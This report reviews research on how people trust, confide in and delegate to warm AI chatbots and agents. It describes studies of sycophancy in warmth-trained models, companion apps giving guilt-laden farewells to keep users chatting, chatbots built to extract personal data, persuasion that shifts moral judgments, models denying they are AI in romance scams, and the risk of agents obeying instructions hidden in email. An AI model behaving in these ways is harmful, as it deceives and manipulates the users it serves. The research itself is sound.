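| Explored how to vote | 11% | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| Trust AI's information and advice completely or quite a lot | 47% | 66% | 38% | 11% |

The first three questions asked whether people had ever done these things, so daily users had more opportunities to say yes. Asking once about mortgages also counts the same as a year of financial planning. These uses are all advice, which the person could ignore.

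Seeing AI as a friend does not seem to lead people to ask it about money. The least sociable companion users were much more likely than the most sociable to call AI a friend, yet 40% of both groups had explored finances with it, and they trusted its advice about equally (48% and 45%). The least sociable users were slightly more likely to have asked about legal matters (35% compared with 29%). This is a rough test because the groups may differ in other ways, but a strong effect of friendship should have produced bigger gaps.

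The Global Dialogues surveys asked a question closer to delegation. In the fourth round, in May 2025, 38% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, as Tech and Social Cohesion reported. The share was 38% again in the sixth round and 36.6% in the ninth, which had 1,103 participants. Participants could agree without much faith in AI, since trust in elected officials was so low.

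People who think AI could make better decisions than politicians don't necessarily want it to take over. In the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked how participants would most like their community to make decisions. 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them, and only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. Even if all of that 3.7% thought AI could decide better than politicians, they would be only about a tenth of the people who think so. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said that it should never set a criminal sentence. Many participants agreed that people should decide because people are the ones affected.

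Participants were just as cautious about their own affairs. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten participants in the sixth round wanted AI to ask permission on high-stakes matters such as money, even if that made it slower. Hardly anyone had delegated financial tasks. Yet chatbots again ranked near the top for trust, so people can evidently trust a chatbot a lot without wanting it to act unsupervised.

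However, that round took place in August 2025, a year before Muse and Dots, and people don't always act on their reservations. In a May 2026 Morning Consult poll of 1,048 American adults, 63% trusted AI only a little or not at all, and 11% said it can be trusted for most tasks and should be adopted widely. Yet the share who use chatbots had risen from 31% to 49% over the previous two years (Laughlin 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). A useful enough agent could likewise spread among people who never came to believe it was benevolent.

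### Warmth, competence and what people hand over

No published experiment appears to have given people a warm or a cold assistant for several weeks and then compared what access they granted it. Researchers have studied trust in general more. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds that trust consistently predicts delegation, along with task difficulty, motivation and perceived risk. Much of that work asked people what they would do in imagined situations, and they might act differently with a real agent.

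People seem much more willing to delegate to an AI they believe is competent. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people could let an AI handle questions about grammar, travel and images. Those who thought it more likely to be right were much more likely to delegate (regression coefficient of 1.6 to 1.8, standard error of about 0.3). General trust in automation also predicted delegation, but knowing more about AI did not.

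Warmth has had little effect on perceived competence or reliance in the experiments so far. The more humanlike chatbot that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested seemed no more competent, the friendlier models in Kirk and colleagues' trial seemed no more helpful, and the companion video did not clearly change how often people accepted a model's answers. If people mostly delegate to AI they consider competent, then warmth may not lead them to delegate much more. However, none of these studies let people hand over anything like an email account, which weakens this argument.

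Conversation can still make advice more persuasive. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation, or when they could ask for one, than when they saw only a number. They gave it less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. They seem to have responded more to reasons than to friendliness, although a wrong answer can also come with a fluent explanation.

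### When people would rather have an adviser

People often prefer advice even when delegation would serve them better. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. Players could use an Advisor, which suggested moves, in one game; a Coach, which commented on the moves they proposed, in another; and a Delegate, which played for them, in the third. All three used the same model, which was better at the game than people were.

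Only 19% of players preferred the Delegate, while 44% preferred the Advisor. But groups made clearly larger joint gains only when they had access to the Delegate. With the other two, players changed or ignored good suggestions and gradually returned to the trades people usually make. By making better offers, Delegates also raised gains by 21.6% for players who were not using one.

So caution can leave people worse off, and someone who delegates out of misplaced affection may still benefit if the agent is good at the job. But benefiting from delegation was easier in the game than it would be in real life. The researchers told each player exactly what every chip was worth, so an agent was unlikely to misunderstand what its user wanted.

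### Personal data and oversight

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people were less comfortable with an agent that knew everything about them, the opposite of what the argument from familiarity implies. They asked 450 Americans for real personal information, including things the participants would not want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for each person in a group chat about work or a family trip, in which software played the other members.

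The researchers randomly varied what information the agent could see and when it needed permission to send a message. People trusted the agent least when it had all their information. Trust was 0.97 points higher when it had none and 0.88 points higher when it had only what they were willing to share. This makes sense because an agent in a group chat can reveal private information as well as use it. Trust did not clearly differ between agents that sent every message without approval and agents that asked each time.

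A version that asked only when it detected sensitive information scored 0.49 points higher on trust than the version that always asked, and its users were better at spotting leaks of their private information. Perhaps people read occasional requests carefully but soon start approving constant ones by habit. If so, a user could approve everything an agent does without supervising it.

A warm relationship might matter more here because it could lead people to check an agent's work less. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. The study did not test whether fondness for an agent has the same effect. Still, someone might plausibly give a friendly agent no more access than a cold one but stop checking what it does.

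### How feeling understood can lead to a bad decision

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) includes a mathematical model of when people delegate, which helps to explain how rapport could mislead them. The user's best choice is ω + θ, where ω is what would suit an average person in the situation and θ is how far this user's tastes differ from the average. The user expects the AI to choose

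ω + r·b + ρ·θ

Here b is the AI's bias, meaning how far its choices stray from what suits the average person, and r is the share of that bias the user allows for. The last term contains ρ, the share of their personal tastes that the user thinks the AI will take into account. If the bias averages out to zero over many decisions, the user expects delegation to cost them

r² × (average of b²) + (1 − ρ)² × θ²

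Suppose b² averages 4, θ² averages 9, and the effort of working out the right choice alone equals a loss of 6. Someone who allows for all the bias (r = 1) and expects no tailoring (ρ = 0) expects to lose 4 + 9 = 13 by delegating, so they decide for themselves. Someone who allows for the same bias but feels that the AI knows them well might set ρ at two-thirds. They expect to lose 4 + 1 = 5, so they delegate. If the AI ignores their tastes, they lose an average of 13, instead of the 6 they would have lost by deciding alone.

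Seeing the AI as humanlike could have a similar effect by lowering r, because the user would expect it to choose as a person would. An assistant with good notes may really take account of its user's tastes, so delegating can be the right decision. But a well-meaning AI that misjudged what its user wanted would cause just as much loss as in the example, because none of that loss comes from malice.

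### A familiar assistant with access to email and payments

Imagine a woman in Ohio who has talked to ChatGPT most days for a year, about recipes, her mother's illness and awkward letters. She now sets up a dot, connects her email and adds a card to the wallet. She asks it to deal with her bills and refunds. Her past conversations answer some of the questions she should be asking:

| Question | What her chats tell her | What they leave open |
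|---|---|---|
| Does it understand her? | Quite a lot about her tastes and how it tends to misread her | Whether it asks or guesses when she is away |
| Does it write good emails? | Yes, after her corrections | How often it would send one that she would have corrected |
| Is it discreet? | It discusses private matters tactfully with her | What it would reveal to a shop or a relative |
| Can strangers misdirect it? | Almost nothing | Whether it would follow instructions hidden in an email |
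| Will it admit mistakes? | It apologizes when she points one out | Whether it would report one she hadn't noticed |

She may not even be dealing with the model she knows. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI introduced a system that sends a dot's tasks to different models, some of which need less computing power than its best one. A model she has never used can handle the refund while the agent still has her notes and a familiar tone.

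She also can't learn from her chats how the company expects to make money from the agent. Meta, for example, promises to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising, while Mark Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps, according to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. The two are compatible, but a user who asks the agent to choose a product has reason to ask where that revenue will come from.

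The number of actions matters too. The 500 harmless chats imply a limit of one failure in 200. That limit may not carry over to a dot's work, but even if it did, a dot taking 20 actions a day could fail up to 0.1 times a day (20 ÷ 200), or about three times a month. In a chat, she would have a chance to catch each failure before acting on it.

The wallet protects her from some of this, since she has to approve each purchase. Email is probably the greater danger, because she can't take back a message to her employer the way she can return a kettle. She can choose which actions the dot takes without asking her, so she could let it draft emails for a few weeks and send them herself. If she sent 100 drafts without needing to correct any, the share needing correction would probably be below 3%, at least for similar emails. That record would be a better reason to let it send routine messages than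 a year of pleasant conversation, but it wouldn't show how the dot responds to an email written to trick it.

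## How these beliefs bear on manipulation and disclosure

A chatbot can also cause harm without access to anyone's email or bank card. People may tell it things that somebody later uses against them, or accept a wrong answer because it sounds kind. An app may keep them talking after they meant to stop. Whoever controls a chatbot can use it to change people's minds or take their money.

Researchers don't seem to have measured belief in a chatbot's goodwill and actual harm in the same people, so it is unclear whether the belief makes people easier to harm in these ways. Instead, they have varied how warm a chatbot is or asked people how empathic it seemed.

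### Telling a chatbot secrets

In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users said they tell AI things they would not tell others. Only 31% said they consider AI a friend, so at least 8% confide in AI without calling it a friend. The same share, 31%, had much trust that their chats are private, so some users must confide in AI without much trust in their privacy.

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Almost all the users (16 to 20, by the researchers' definition) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Some had told a chatbot about trauma or grief. One woman had talked to a chatbot about her father's death and felt understood when it referred to their earlier conversations.

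Yet almost all of them also regarded AI's empathy as a simulation. Most thought that a chatbot could understand and help them but could not care about them or share their feelings. This made it easier for one man to confide in ChatGPT, because he didn't feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. If people confide in chatbots even when they don't believe the chatbots care about them, correcting a mistaken belief in AI's goodwill may not make them much more careful.

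A few participants assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would protect their data better. One man said he would probably share more with a chatbot meant for emotional support, because its creators would presumably prioritize security. That is a reasonable guess about a product's purpose, but a company can make any chatbot sound gentle without changing who can read the chats.

A few people (at most five, by the same definition) also felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and responded to their irritation with sympathy instead of fixing the problem. Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, and relied on participants' memories, so the interviews can't show how much more people disclose because a chatbot seems empathic.

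In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with four kinds of instructions. The ordinary chatbot was not told to collect personal information, and the other three were. A blunt one just asked for it. A helpful one dealt with the user's request before asking. A sympathetic one did this too, and also offered emotional support, promised confidentiality and told short stories about other people's similar experiences, so that sharing would feel mutual. The researchers told participants the real purpose only afterwards.

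Software counted the personal details in each conversation. The researchers also checked some participants' statements against their Prolific records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details.

| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Perceived privacy risk | People confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest | Lower | 3 |
| Sympathetic | More than the ordinary one | Lower | 4 |
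| Helpful | Most, level with the blunt one | Higher | 17 |
| Blunt | Most, level with the helpful one | Higher | 16 |

The sympathetic chatbot followed the same steps as the helpful one but added warmth, so comparing the two shows roughly what warmth contributed. People revealed less to the sympathetic chatbot than to the helpful one, but they were less suspicious of it and apparently lied to it less. Someone collecting data may well find a few true details more useful than many doubtful ones. People trusted the sympathetic chatbot as much as the ordinary one. Nobody reported discomfort with it, while discomfort came up in a third of conversations with the blunt chatbot.

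Here it seems to have been people who reciprocated, returning the chatbot's apparent kindness by telling it about themselves. But the researchers did not test the sympathy separately from the promise of confidentiality, so the promise may explain part of the effect.

People were also more likely to disclose information to a chatbot than on a form, even when the chatbot wasn't especially warm. When Zhan and colleagues offered people a more personalized chat in return for filling in a form, only 24% disclosed anything. More than 90% did so with the three data-collecting chatbots, including the blunt one.

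### Kind answers and correct answers

People who make the argument from character take a chatbot's kindness as a sign of other good qualities, such as honesty. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training a model to be warmer can make it less honest.

They started with 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer while keeping its content the same. Then they trained five models on the rewritten replies, and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm ones made more mistakes on all four kinds of question, and the gap depended on what else the user said:

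| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A sad user who asked a warm model 100 such questions would get about 12 more wrong answers than from the original model. In this test, users' sadness affected this gap more than their statements of closeness to the model, which did not clearly change it.

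To check whether any extra training would have caused the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies, which were direct and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so extra training alone probably didn't cause the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so a company that relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

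Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Someone who asks a chatbot to be warmer may therefore get slightly less accurate answers.

The paper's abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average of 7.4 for plain questions. The models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training, which could avoid the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. No users took part, so the study can't show whether people who are fond of a chatbot are less likely to notice its mistakes. It does undermine the inference that a kind chatbot is an honest one, because a warmer manner in these models was, if anything, a sign of less reliable answers.

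A chatbot's agreement is most harmful when the user's belief is dangerous. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) review what is known about chatbots and delusions. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for two people sharing a delusion and reinforcing it in each other. They propose that something similar can happen with a chatbot. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain. The user's later messages state the suspicion more strongly, which makes the chatbot more likely to agree again.

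Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients at British mental health clinics. The team also had one language model play both the user and the chatbot in 300 short conversations, and found that paranoia in either role increased paranoia in the other. No human took part, so this is evidence about the model. Dohnány and colleagues say that nobody knows how common the pattern is. Lopez's account of parasitic personas describes much the same pattern.

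### Staying after goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which signals that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond. The researchers ran 200 short chats on each app, with a language model writing the user's side. At the end of each chat, they sent a farewell and recorded the reply.

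On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, with some suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.ai at 26.5%. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they can't have been a response to a long relationship.

The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. By the rule of three, its true rate is probably below 1.5% (3 ÷ 200). Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it sold no premium features. Its result suggests that companies can avoid these replies.

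The 1,200 farewells were scripted, although the abstract describes them as "real". In a separate check of genuine conversations on other chatbots, 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye. If that also holds for the five apps, roughly 4% to 9% of their chats would include a manipulative farewell (0.374 × 0.115 and 0.374 × 0.232). Heavy users would probably see more of them, because people said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

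The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 Americans talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave or keep chatting. Another 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
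|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer, though only by a minute or so. The hint made people curious, and the more forceful replies made some angry enough to answer back, but people did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The hint was the most effective reply and the least risky for the company. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to quit.

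Politeness also played a part. It is harmless in itself, but it gives companies a way to keep people in a conversation with a chatbot. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. Just over half of the people who responded to Jessie's pleas of need did so politely. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

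Guilt did not explain why people stayed, as expected after only 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. It may matter more in long relationships. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Laestadius and colleagues in which some Replika users felt obliged to care for the chatbot or appease it. These users were responding to a companion that seemed needy, rather than trying to protect themselves from a powerful AI.

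In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people are easier to keep in a conversation when they have known the companion longer. They had 1,160 people talk to it for either 5 or 15 minutes, and the hint worked equally well on both groups. This shows that the tactic does not need rapport. It doesn't rule out that rapport would strengthen the tactic, because ten extra minutes of conversation is much less than a year of companionship.

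### Changing people's moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one case, a manager promoted a relative who was bad at her job. Each person discussed four of the cases with a chatbot set up to change their rating and four with a neutral one. They rated the cases again straight afterwards, and 47 did so again about two weeks later.

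| Discussion | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes lasted for two weeks, which is striking, but the design leaves room for another explanation. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it always pushed towards the middle. Ratings also tend to move that way on their own. If someone rates an act unusually harshly because they are in a bad mood, their next rating will probably be milder. Ratings of the neutral cases started near the middle on average, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Choosing the direction of the chatbot's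 argument at random would have been a stronger safeguard.

Participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found it about as convincing. The researchers conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them, although equal ratings are only indirect evidence of that. The result shows that a chatbot can be persuasive without being especially likeable. It is not yet known whether the same arguments would work better coming from a companion the user already loves.

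Such persuasion can also do good. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The danger depends on who decides what the chatbot argues for, and a user who trusts a persona may not think to ask who that is.

### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text message before steering the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. Most were low-level workers, many of whom had been trafficked. The interviewees said the operations were already using language models. In one division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. This work is mostly conversation, so it could be automated.

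The researchers then compared a language model with human operators. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, a model and a human, believing that both were human. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human. The exact size of the gap is uncertain with so few participants, but the results give no sign that a model is worse than a person at winning trust.

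The participants in this experiment trusted what they took to be a person, so their beliefs about AI could not have protected or endangered them. Those beliefs could matter when a victim knows they are talking to AI. A victim who thinks a chatbot has no motive to cheat them may be right about the model but forget the person who wrote its instructions. The member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who was sure that their AI partner would never take their money was also assuming that nobody who controlled it would use it to do so.

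### Seeming human and seeming intelligent

Many warnings about companion chatbots assume that people are easier to influence when they see a chatbot as humanlike. Dohnány and colleagues share this concern but note that direct evidence for it is limited. They cite a 2025 study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, in which people answered general knowledge questions and could change their minds in response to a chatbot. People's beliefs about the chatbot's intelligence predicted these changes better than their beliefs about its consciousness.

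This makes sense for questions of fact, since a conscious adviser could still be ignorant. It also fits the evidence that people delegate more to AI they consider competent. If the pattern holds more widely, people may become easier to sway as models get more capable, whether or not they grow fonder of the models. But trivia is a poor stand-in for a question such as whether to leave a husband, where people may care more about an adviser's goodwill.

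Rapport appears to matter more among people who use AI for emotional support. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, interviews and 75 chat transcripts from 24 adults who used AI in this way at least once a week. The participants' trust came partly from familiarity, which grew as the chatbot tailored its replies to them. It also came from having a fairly subtle idea of what AI is and from knowing that they controlled the conversation. Trust based on the last two sources could make a person more careful.

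The chatbots' language was consistently personal, positive and persuasive. Volpato and colleagues think this helped to build trust and discouraged people from remembering that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. Rapport could plausibly make people less cautious in this way, but this is the researchers' interpretation of a small group of volunteers, and they had no comparison group with a colder chatbot.

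A direct test would measure people's belief in a chatbot's goodwill before exposing them to a harmless version of one of these risks. Researchers could adapt Zhan and colleagues' experiment by first asking participants whether they expect AI to act in their interests. If those who said yes disclosed no more than the others, the assumed link between this belief and these risks would look doubtful, at least for disclosing secrets.

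### Wary users

Many people do protect their personal information. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, participants talking to the blunt and helpful chatbots made up names for themselves, or named a continent when asked for their country. One introduced himself as "Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)". When the chatbot Jessie said that it existed only for its user, somebody replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol."

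People seem to notice bad manners more readily than risk. They lied to chatbots that abruptly asked for their data but told the truth to a sympathetic one that was also collecting it. They wanted to quit an app that begged or bullied them, but did not blame it for a well-placed hint. Even a wary user may therefore be badly prepared for a pleasant chatbot. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed did nothing to protect their privacy in empathic conversations. A few typed instead of speaking because they got carried away more easily in voice chats.

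### Protective measures

Warning people about manipulation by AI may not be enough to protect them. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even when researchers had told them about the bias. Explaining how language models work may help a little, as it did in Chen and colleagues' video experiment.

Well-timed interruptions look more promising. Zhang and colleagues' agents helped people spot leaks by asking for permission only at sensitive moments, and a companion app could likewise tell users when they are about to reveal something private.

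Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used automatic filters on romance scam conversations, and none of the filters flagged any of them. Each message looks harmless by itself, such as a question about somebody's day, and the harm comes from what the sender is working towards. The researchers also found that models from all the major vendors would pose as human and deny being AI, even when explicitly prompted to disclose that they were AI. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves would give little protection if criminals could get around it so easily.

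Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers train models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist challenging a client. They have not tested whether this would keep the models both warm and honest. The people Cao and colleagues interviewed asked for other changes, including a switch to turn empathy off, automatic deletion of sensitive chats and independent checks that companies delete them.

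By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had already passed chatbot laws, out of more than 30 where lawmakers had introduced bills, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The report finds little evidence on whether particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, and describes the available policies as untested. JCOTS still recommends legislation, because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies' voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm from social media. It wants laws to target design features rather than what chatbots say, and to make companies share more information. It also wants legislators to review the effects of any law they pass, which would provide some of the missing evidence.
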